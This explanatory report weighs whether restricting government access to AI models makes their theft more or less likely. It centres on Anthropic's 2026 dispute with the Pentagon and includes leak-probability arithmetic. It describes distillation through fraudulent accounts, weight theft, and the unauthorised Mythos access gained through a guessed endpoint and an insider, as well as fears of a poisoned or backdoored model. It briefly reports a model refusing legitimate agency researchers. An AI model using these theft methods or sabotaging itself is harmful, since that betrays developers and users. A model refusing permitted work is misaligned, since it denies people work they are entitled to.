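# Whether restricting government access to AI technology reduces or increases the risk of its theft

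## What it means to restrict a government's access, and what can be stolen

Companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes limit how their own government may use them, or decline to supply them at all. Analysts disagree about whether such restrictions make a rival state less or more likely to steal the technology.

Some argue that a rival will steal a withheld system anyway, so withholding it weakens only the home country. Others say that each additional user, copy and contractor creates another opportunity for theft. A third group thinks good protection matters more than who has access. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises because people use "access" and "theft" to mean several quite different things.

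### What a developer can hold back

An AI model of this kind consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Most customers of the leading companies never get a copy. They have hosted access, which means they send questions to a model running on someone else's computers and receive answers.

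A developer can restrict its own government's access in four main ways. The bluntest is to refuse to sell, which leaves the government with no contract, accounts or copy of the model. The developer can also supply the model with usage limits, either in the contract or as refusals built into the model. It can provide hosted access while keeping the weights. Or it can delay a new model or release it to selected customers first.

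A developer can limit how a customer uses its model through contract terms or through training. A contract term works only if the customer keeps its word, and the developer may have no way to check. If the developer instead trains the model to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them, the limit doesn't depend on the customer's promise.

A company can withhold a model from most of the public and still give the government access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in April 2026 that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, and later gave government partners access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

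### What a thief can take

The most complete loss is theft of the model's weights. The thief gets a copy of the whole model that nobody can take back, and can run it in private and retrain it to remove any refusals the developer built in.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. It requires only the chance to ask a great many questions. Research secrets are the methods, data recipes and experimental results behind a model, which are found in internal documents and in employees' heads. They help a rival build its next model as well as imitate the current one. Unauthorised use means that an outsider gets into a hosted model with a stolen login or under a false name. This is the only one of the four losses that a developer can stop after the fact, by closing the account, though it can't take back the answers already given.

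The risk of a model's weights being stolen depends on how many places hold a copy and how many people can reach it. Refusing to sell to a government keeps both numbers down, and so does giving it hosted access from the developer's own machines. Neither protects the developer's own copy, which exists from the day training ends, so delaying a release does not protect the weights either. Usage limits do almost nothing to prevent this theft, because a thief is not bound by the contract that sets them.

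The risk of distillation depends on who can query a model and how easily a rival can pass for one of those users. Barring the government from a model that anyone else can buy access to doesn't make distillation harder. Selective release does, for as long as it lasts, but hosted access doesn't, because distillers copy a model using its answers.

The risk of unauthorised use rises with the number of accounts. A few thousand civil servants add little to the total for a mass-market product, but government accounts may be a large share of the logins worth stealing when only a handful of agencies and firms can use a model. Restricting government access has the least effect on the theft of research secrets, because the developer holds them whether or not it sells to the government. The exception is a close partnership, in which the developer's engineers and the government's specialists work together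 and learn things from each other.

The arrangement that military customers use blurs these distinctions. On classified networks, the developer hands over the model, and a contractor, a cloud provider or the military itself runs it. To an analyst, this feels like ordinary hosted access, but a copy of the model is now running on computers that the developer does not control.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

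The best-documented recent case of a company restricting its own government is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War). The two had worked closely before the dispute. Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to put them on the government's classified networks, and it says its work for the military began in June 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude was still the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

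Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one, and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills targets without a human decision.

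In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language.

Anthropic's stated reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomy, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes possible a scale of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon's reason was about authority. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, added that at a December 2025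 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Amodei answered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive had asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's part in a mission abroad, which media reports in the court record identify as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials took the question as a warning that Claude might fail in the field, which worsened the dispute. Lin found that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the mission.

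On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, and take Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be calling the company a danger to national security while implying that it was indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

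The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company doing business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3 under two statutes, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days. Michael nonetheless emailed Amodei on March 4 about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here". Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost through any transition.

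### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each statute, and got opposite results.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit the statute before her, in which Congress defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Negotiating openly over contract terms does not meet that definition. The Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere.

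On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In that act Congress wrote "any person" instead of the older law's "adversary", and included the risk that such a person might "manipulate" a product. The court reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she believed Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind, not an American company that builds its safety restrictions in the open, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic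 Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The two rulings also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its usage limits. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". They can both be right, because Anthropic cannot change a model it has already delivered but does decide how to train the next version. By the summer, the government's lawyers had shifted from worrying about a shutdown during an operation to worrying about a doctored update.

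There was little evidence that Claude had ever failed a government user. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions refusals to answer researchers at one agency. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

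Some of the Pentagon's defenders distinguish between kinds of restriction more sharply than either court did. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, grants in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a supplier selling a system on which missions depend and then reserving control over lawful uses of it. This position is coherent, but because it rules out usage limits, it pushes a developer with scruples towards refusing to sell at all, which is the bluntest restriction available.

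The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it on October 13, and the government urged the court to refuse on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

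### What the dispute has to do with theft

The "supply-chain risk" designation had less to do with theft than the term suggests. In the memo behind it, Michael described the danger that Anthropic, as the supplier, might disable Claude, alter it, or leave a hidden way in. The dispute over the two limits would not have made it easier or harder for a rival state to copy Claude. The military already had the model, and if Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause in February, the same copies would have stayed on the same networks, within reach of the same people.

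Over time, the contract's limits could slightly reduce the risk of theft. A weapon with a model on board carries a copy of the weights to where an enemy might capture it, and a mass surveillance programme would presumably give many more people access to Claude. These are guesses about uses that the contract ruled out.

The government's 180-day order is what actually changed who could reach Claude. If carried out in full, it removes a set of copies and a large group of contractors as targets for theft, but Anthropic's own servers stay as attractive as before. It also leaves the American military without a model that Hegseth himself credited with "exquisite capabilities". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October brief in which seventeen former national security officials made a similar complaint, that the ruling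 could deprive the government of advanced AI while the country competes with China.

Even this break was partial. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos in April, a few weeks after the designation, and White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. So the most public rupture yet between an AI developer and its government is not a clear example of a developer withholding a model. It may, however, have put at risk the state's willingness to help a developer guard its weights, though neither ruling was decided on that issue.

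## The argument that withheld technology will be stolen anyway

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had told the company Chinese groups were stealing its models and would remove the guardrails and "use them against us". Anthropic's limits, he argued, would then leave American forces with the less capable version of the same system (All-In, *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic*, 2026).

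This is probably the plainest statement of the argument by a senior American official. Several technology investors predicted the same theft before him but mostly drew other conclusions.

### Who has made the argument

A well-known early version of this argument concerned Google and China. In July 2019 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the defence-software company Palantir and a director of Facebook, gave the opening speech at a conservative conference in Washington. He complained that Google was trying to bring its search engine back to China while letting a Pentagon contract for its AI tools lapse, according to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts*. He speculated that Google's managers might believe Chinese spies had infiltrated the company so deeply that any technology it didn't let out the front door "gets stolen out the backdoor anyway",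 as the blogger Gruber (2019) transcribed it.

Thiel called this reasoning bad and short-term. It was also a reason for dealing openly with a rival, not for supplying one's own government. He offered no evidence that spies had infiltrated Google, or that its managers thought so, and he posed his claims as questions for the FBI and the CIA to ask. The line about the front door and the back door is therefore a critic's guess at Google's motive for working with the Chinese military, which the company denied doing.

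Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made this prediction in March 2024 while arguing online with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI. Khosla had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research and had compared advanced AI to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Andreessen replied that the Manhattan Project had security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock, and that he saw nothing of the kind at OpenAI, as Fortune (2024) reported. He said a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He assumed that China had fully penetrated every such American lab and was downloading all their research and code each night.

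Andreessen wrote that the obvious conclusion was that the government must nationalise OpenAI at once. He later clarified that he opposed government intervention and was attacking closed development, as Hetzner reported in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (2024). The nightly downloads were an assumption he made in a polemic. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, agreed only that a state could easily steal the company's intellectual property, not that one already had.

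Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted Andreessen's thread in earnest a few months later. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AI companies cannot keep out a determined state without their own government's help. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights despite an all-out private security effort, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below ten per cent would take something close to a government project. Aschenbrenner argued that only a government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases and draw on what the National Security Agency knows about foreign attackers. He conceded that the government's own security record is imperfect.

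Aschenbrenner rejected this fatalism. He noted that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and guessed that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He argued that China had not yet made its greatest effort, so the companies only had to stay ahead of the spying they faced. He also cited the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists made a mistake in their own measurements, had nothing to check them against, and chose a worse material for their reactor. According to Aschenbrenner, Fermi's secrecy helped to doom the German bomb.

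He also predicted that the companies would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. In May 2026 Michael told a Senate subcommittee that the United States still led by six to 12 months and that a government evaluation had found the lead growing, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The lead has survived, though nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much larger it would be without theft.

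Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, has gone furthest in treating secrecy as hopeless. Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion", according to the summary of his views in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026). That phrase comes from the publicity notes of their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and may be stronger than anything he said himself. The inference is weak, because a company can employ many people from a country without employing many of its spies. Horowitz concludes that American companies should release their models openly, so that the world doesn't build on Chinese ones. In July he still argued for open models, partly on security grounds, in Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's *Ben Horowitz* (2026).

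Michael applied the prediction to a developer's dealings with its own military. He had some grounds for it, including Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distil it. Anthropic warned that models made this way were unlikely to keep their guardrails and could end up in foreign military and surveillance systems, Fox News reported. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that Chinese commentators called this a thief crying thief, because they say Anthropic trained its own models on text it took from the internet without permission. Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) supports Michael on military use. It reported in July that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train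 defence systems.

Still, theft was a side point for him. On the same podcast, as in his memo, his main worry was that the supplier might interfere with Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) recounts his example of a rogue developer who might "poison the model" or train it to hallucinate on purpose. That week he also gave Pirate Wires (2026) a long account of his objections, which ranged from 25 pages of prohibitions to the 90 seconds available for stopping a hypersonic missile but did not include theft.

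### The argument step by step

Nobody on this list has set the argument out in full. Applied to a developer that restricts its own government, a strong version would go like this:

1. A rival state will probably obtain the technology, by taking the weights, distilling the model or stealing the research behind it.
2. Restricting the home government does not make this any less likely.
3. What the rival obtains will be good enough to matter in a conflict.
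4. The rival will use it without the developer's limits.
5. The home government cannot get something equally good elsewhere in time.
6. Restricting the home government therefore costs the rival nothing and weakens the home side.

The argument works even if theft is uncertain. A 40 per cent chance is enough, provided that the chance stays the same whatever access the developer gives its own government.

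There is plenty of evidence that China obtains some American AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese firms. The Ding case involved research secrets and Anthropic's complaint involved distillation, but neither involved stolen model weights, which a rival would need to have the same model as the Pentagon.

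A distilled copy is worse than the original. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that a White House memo of April 2026 described industrial-scale Chinese campaigns to extract American models, but added that the copies do not match the originals' full abilities. Michael's comparison of an unrestricted Claude with a restricted one therefore overstates what distillation gives China. A weaker model without limits could still beat a stronger one with them, but only at tasks that the limits rule out or that the stronger model refuses.

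In this dispute, that means the two uses Anthropic still ruled out. A Chinese copy of Claude seems unlikely to give the Pentagon a reason to watch Americans. Michael's argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, because a rival that fields them may react faster than any force that waits for a human decision. But if Claude is too unreliable for the job, as Amodei argued, a stolen copy would be too. The thief may tolerate more accidents, which would be a military advantage, but a smaller one than having a better weapon.

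The claim that the Pentagon has nowhere else to go is the weakest step in this case. By early March 2026 the Pentagon had reached an agreement with OpenAI and brought in xAI for classified work, and it was trying to add Google. Michael told the podcast that he wanted all of them for redundancy, and that he expected OpenAI's coding tool to be close to Anthropic's within a year. By September up to two million people a week were using the Pentagon's own AI platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. One company's refusal does little harm when the Pentagon has these alternatives. The argument would be much stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limits, or if one of them were years ahead of the rest.

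Michael also doesn't follow the theft argument to its conclusion. He said that a company that doesn't want the military to use its products for war shouldn't sell to the military. But if China is going to steal Claude and use it against American forces, refusing to sell leaves those forces worse off than selling with two contractual limits. Someone relying on the theft argument would therefore object more to a refusal. Michael's acceptance of one suggests that his real concern was depending on an unpredictable supplier, as he said himself.

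Finally, the argument leaves out timing. A rival that steals a model two years after its release gains much less than one that steals it in the first week. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimated that the American lead of six to nine months would be closer to 18 months without distillation. Anthropic has an interest in that estimate, but if it is even roughly right, a measure that only delays theft is worth having, even if China eventually gets the technology.

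### Fixed risk and raised risk

The claim that restricting the home government's access to AI technology does not make theft less likely has two versions. In the first, theft is equally likely whether or not the government has access. In the second, withholding the technology makes theft more likely because the developer loses the state's protection.

The fixed-risk version holds only if a thief would target the developer's own systems whether or not the government had access, and if the government's copies and users give the thief no useful extra route. This is easiest to believe when the developer's security is terrible. If China already downloads everything every night, one more copy on a military network does not add to the risk. It gets harder to believe as developers improve their security, because a thief who cannot get into the company's servers will look for the model somewhere else.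 A company that fixed its security in response to Andreessen's complaint would therefore undermine the fixed-risk case for giving its government a copy.

The fixed-risk version is almost trivially true for distillation of a product on open sale, which was the subject of Michael's Senate testimony. It is much weaker for theft of the weights, which does more damage, because the number of copies affects the risk.

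The argument that withholding protects nothing also does not address Anthropic's actual reasons for its limits, which would stand even if theft were certain. It would be a good reply to a company that withheld its model from the government to protect it from spies, but Anthropic never gave that reason.

The claim that restricting government access raises the risk of theft is harder to defend, because it requires three things to be true. State protection must reduce theft substantially. The state must give that protection to developers that grant it access and deny it to those that don't. And the benefit must exceed any added risk from the government's own copies, users and contractors.

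Aschenbrenner's essay makes the best case for state protection, but its key number comes from one anonymous expert and applies to a government effort that does not exist yet. The government's existing efforts are less impressive. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese theft of technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

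The government also does not seem to reserve its protection for cooperative companies. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2026 that American firms face China's intelligence apparatus, which he called the world's largest, mostly on their own. "We would not ask our companies to fund their own defense" against a foreign army, he said, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*. Lyons was describing American companies in general, and if the government leaves nearly all of them exposed, a developer that falls out with it has little protection to lose. That could change if the government built the kind of programme Aschenbrenner wants and required developers to give it access to their technology in order to join.

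Even then, making the government's help conditional on unrestricted military use would be a political choice. Almost none of the measures Aschenbrenner lists require such use. The National Security Agency can test a company's defences, and security officers can vet its staff, under a contract that still forbids mass surveillance. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance while its limits on use were in force.

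The two versions contradict each other. If the chance of theft is 40 per cent with or without government access, then protection from spies is not a reason to give access. The same is true if China will get everything whatever anyone does, because the state's help could not prevent the theft. If giving access would cut the chance to 20 per cent, then the theft was not going to happen "anyway", because the risk depends partly on the developer's choice. One then has to ask whether that choice could also raise the risk.

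The claims that withheld technology will be stolen anyway and that government protection would reduce theft can both be true if they apply to different things. Research ideas may leak at the same rate whatever the government does, while model weights might be much safer under state guard because they are stored on a limited number of machines. Aschenbrenner would not accept that leaks of research ideas are inevitable, since he thinks companies can defend their research secrets too.

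In June 2026, Michael said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation, according to Stassis's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026). This fits badly with the claim that the risk of theft is fixed, because safeguards would be pointless if nothing could stop the theft. A charitable reading is that the models are leaking now and the military needs full use of them until the companies stop the leaks. But then the case for lifting the limits weakens as the companies' security improves.

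### One prediction, many policies

People have used the prediction that AI technology will leak to support very different policies. Thiel imagined Google managers using it to justify dealing with China. Aschenbrenner used it to argue for a state security programme, Horowitz for publishing the technology, and Michael for dropping limits on the home country's military.

On June 12, 2026, the White House responded to fears that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, by placing the company's two most capable models under export controls. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, this was the first time the government had controlled a frontier model itself and not just the chips that run it. The controls would have barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, so the company withdrew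 both models from the market, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The government later removed the controls.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "will". Some people, including Horowitz according to his firm's summary, mean that the technology will leak whatever anyone does. If so, secrecy has drawbacks and no benefits, and it makes sense to publish the technology or at least use it freely. Others, including Aschenbrenner and the White House, mean that it will leak if companies carry on as they are, which is a reason for companies to change.

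Michael and Horowitz both accept that withheld technology will be stolen anyway, but that prediction doesn't settle their disagreement about what to do. Open release would certainly give China the model on the first day, while supplying the Pentagon would not. Michael told the Senate that copies without guardrails could serve as cyber, biological or chemical weapons, so he would presumably consider publishing the most capable models a disaster. Horowitz sees a greater danger in the world coming to depend on Chinese models.

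### Two arguments that do not depend on theft

People easily confuse the argument from theft with two other arguments from the same months, in which the government also ends up getting what it wants.

Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, the company through which the Pentagon mainly used Claude, argues that rivals will build the technology themselves. He said he would favour very heavy legal constraints if he knew that China, Russia and Iran wouldn't build such systems. Because he is sure they will, he thinks the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use the technology, according to Mathews's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made a similar argument in September when he rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", MeriTalk reported.

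If every American company had perfect security, nobody could say that China would steal Claude anyway, but Karp's argument would be unaffected. That makes it more robust than the theft argument. It is also compatible with secrecy, since a country can arm itself against what its rivals build while guarding its own designs. Karp's version is narrower than it first sounds. He wants the wide licence for war against foreign enemies, but he favours limits on how domestic agencies use AI and has suggested that Silicon Valley companies agree on them. On domestic surveillance, he may be closer to Anthropic's position than to the "all lawful uses" clause, although he denied that the Pentagon had any plans for such surveillance.

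Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that if AI is that powerful, a private company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a power base that could rival the state. He argues that no government will tolerate this, so Anthropic can either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

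Thompson's argument does not depend on spies. Perfect security would, if anything, worsen the problem Thompson describes, since the company would then have sole control of the weapon. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) makes a similar point with a story in which a private firm invents the atomic bomb in 1945 and offers President Truman a version that disarms itself over cities. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, reaches a similar conclusion from the democratic principle that elected leaders, not company executives, should decide how the military fights.

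The podcaster Robert Wiblin replied to Thompson in March 2026 that a government's reaction may be predictable without being right. He also doubted that Thompson had identified the Pentagon's real motive. He argued that a government that feared private control of something like a nuclear weapon would regulate the whole industry and try to stop the designs from leaking to China, rather than single out one company over a contract. The export controls in June weaken part of his reply, because they showed that the government did worry about leaks. But they also applied to a single company, and they restricted who could use its models without giving the Pentagon any more access to them.

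## The argument that every additional user is another way out

In April 2026 a handful of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. "It was bound to happen," said David Lindner, the security chief of the firm Contrast Security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). Lindner thought that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access. The more widely Anthropic granted access, the more likely the model was to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

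The main argument for restricting government access is that every additional user is another way for the technology to get out. Anyone who can reach a secret can sell it, leak it or lose a password to it. Giving a government access means adding officials, contractors and the contractors' suppliers, often on networks that the developer can't inspect. Spies and hackers have breached government agencies before. If the government runs its own copy, thieves have one more copy to target, and an enemy might capture one in the field. The argument assumes only that some civil servants might make mistakes, not that they are more careless than Anthropic's engineers.

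The White House has used the same argument against Anthropic. In late April it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Its reasons were security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

### The arithmetic of leaks

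Suppose that each person with access has some probability pᵢ of causing a leak in a given year, and that one person's leak has nothing to do with another's. The chance that a particular person doesn't leak is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these together for everyone gives the chance that nobody leaks, so the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means "multiply for every person". If all N people have the same probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N.

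If each person has a 0.01 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, or one in 10,000, the chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 leaks is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The chance of a leak is therefore about 9.5 per cent a year. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 government users to groups of different sizes.

| People who already have access | Yearly chance of a leak | After adding 1,000 government users | Increase in points |
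|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.4% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 66.7% | 3.5 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 99.4% | less than 0.1 |

The chance that at least one newcomer leaks is the same 9.5 per cent in every row. But a newcomer's leak changes the outcome only in a year when nobody else leaks, which happens in about 37 years out of 100 in a group of 10,000.

Government access adds the least risk of theft where the technology is already widely exposed. The fixed-risk version of the theft argument is therefore nearly true of a company that leaks constantly, but a developer that has kept its secret among 100 people has far more to lose by sharing it.

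P is the chance of at least one leak, which is the right measure for model weights because a rival needs to steal them only once. Every stolen login does its own damage, so the expected number of leaks is a better measure for logins. In every row of the table, 1,000 more users add 0.1 expected leaks a year, however many people already had access.

The probability of a leak also differs from person to person, so who the new users are can matter more than how many there are. If careful vetting brings each government user's yearly chance of leaking down to 0.002 per cent, they add 1.8 percentage points to the risk of a company with 1,000 people. If they are five times as likely to leak as the company's staff, they add about 36 points.

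Military use may also raise everyone's probability. Spies will presumably spend more of their limited time and money on a model that an opposing army relies on, since a stolen copy would let them look for inputs that confuse it. They could try to get it by bribing the developer's staff instead of going through the army. Doubling everyone's yearly chance to 0.02 per cent raises the probability for a group of 10,000 from 63 to 86 per cent, much more than adding 1,000 users would. This part of the case for restriction therefore still applies where the technology is already exposed.

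Nobody seems to have measured the effect, though. It may be small for a model like Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, whose hacking abilities already make it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How long secrets have lasted

The figure of one in 10,000 is only an example, but there has been at least one attempt to estimate a real one. David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would have come to light quickly, given how many people would have had to keep quiet. He calculated the chance L that a secret gets out within t years as

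L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the leak formula for people with equal probabilities. Grimes treats it as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks occur at random. For 1,000 people, each with a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, his formula gives 9.1 per cent in the first year, close to the 9.5 per cent above. For 10,000 people it gives 47 per cent, compared with 63 per cent from the leak formula, because his average can never exceed one leak a year, however large the group. If anything, his model understates the risk for large groups.

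Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed after about six years; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated for decades; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests. His estimates range from about four leaks per million people per year at the NSA to about 245 per million at the FBI laboratory, so one in 10,000 lies between them. For a group of 1,000 people, the chance of a leak in a year is 0.4 per cent at the NSA's rate and about 22 per cent at the laboratory's.

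He also calculated how large a group can be while keeping its chance of exposure under 5 per cent. At the lowest rate, the limit was about 2,500 people for five years and about 1,250 for ten. At the FBI laboratory's rate, the five-year limit would be about 42 people.

A sixtyfold range is too wide to base policy on, and Grimes was open about the weaknesses of his data. He used secrets that had been exposed, which makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. To compensate, he counted everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA employees, although only people who know a secret can reveal it. In a *Correction* (2016) he fixed the formula for groups that change in size. The fix matters for a model like Mythos, because the number of organisations with access to it roughly tripled in two months, but it doesn't affect his results for constant groups.

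A bigger problem with applying Grimes's rates to AI is that all three cases involved wrongdoing that an insider made public. An engineer who sells model weights to a foreign service has a different motive and tries to keep the sale secret. The rates describe whistleblowers and blunders, and the rate for spies could be higher or lower.

### Where counting heads goes wrong

Both formulas assume that leaks are independent, and Grimes repeats the assumption in his later article *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. It may be reasonable for whistleblowers, who each act on their own conscience, but it is a bad assumption for hacking. If 1,000 officials use a model through one network, a single break-in exposes all of them, and one more official adds almost nothing to the risk. A second network with its own administrators adds a lot, even if only ten people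 use it. For this kind of theft, it makes more sense to count networks, copies and contractors than people.

The number of users is also a poor measure of the risk that the weights will be stolen, since people with hosted access don't hold the weights and have a pᵢ of effectively zero unless they can break into the servers. That risk depends on the developer's engineers and whoever runs the machines that hold a copy. Lindner's thousands of users therefore created thousands of ways to use Mythos without permission but very few ways to steal its weights.

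The break-in he was discussing shows both problems. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, with 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations. The same day, members of a private online chat group that hunts for unreleased models got in by guessing the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they had help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the contractor evaluated Anthropic's models. The group also used information hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training data.

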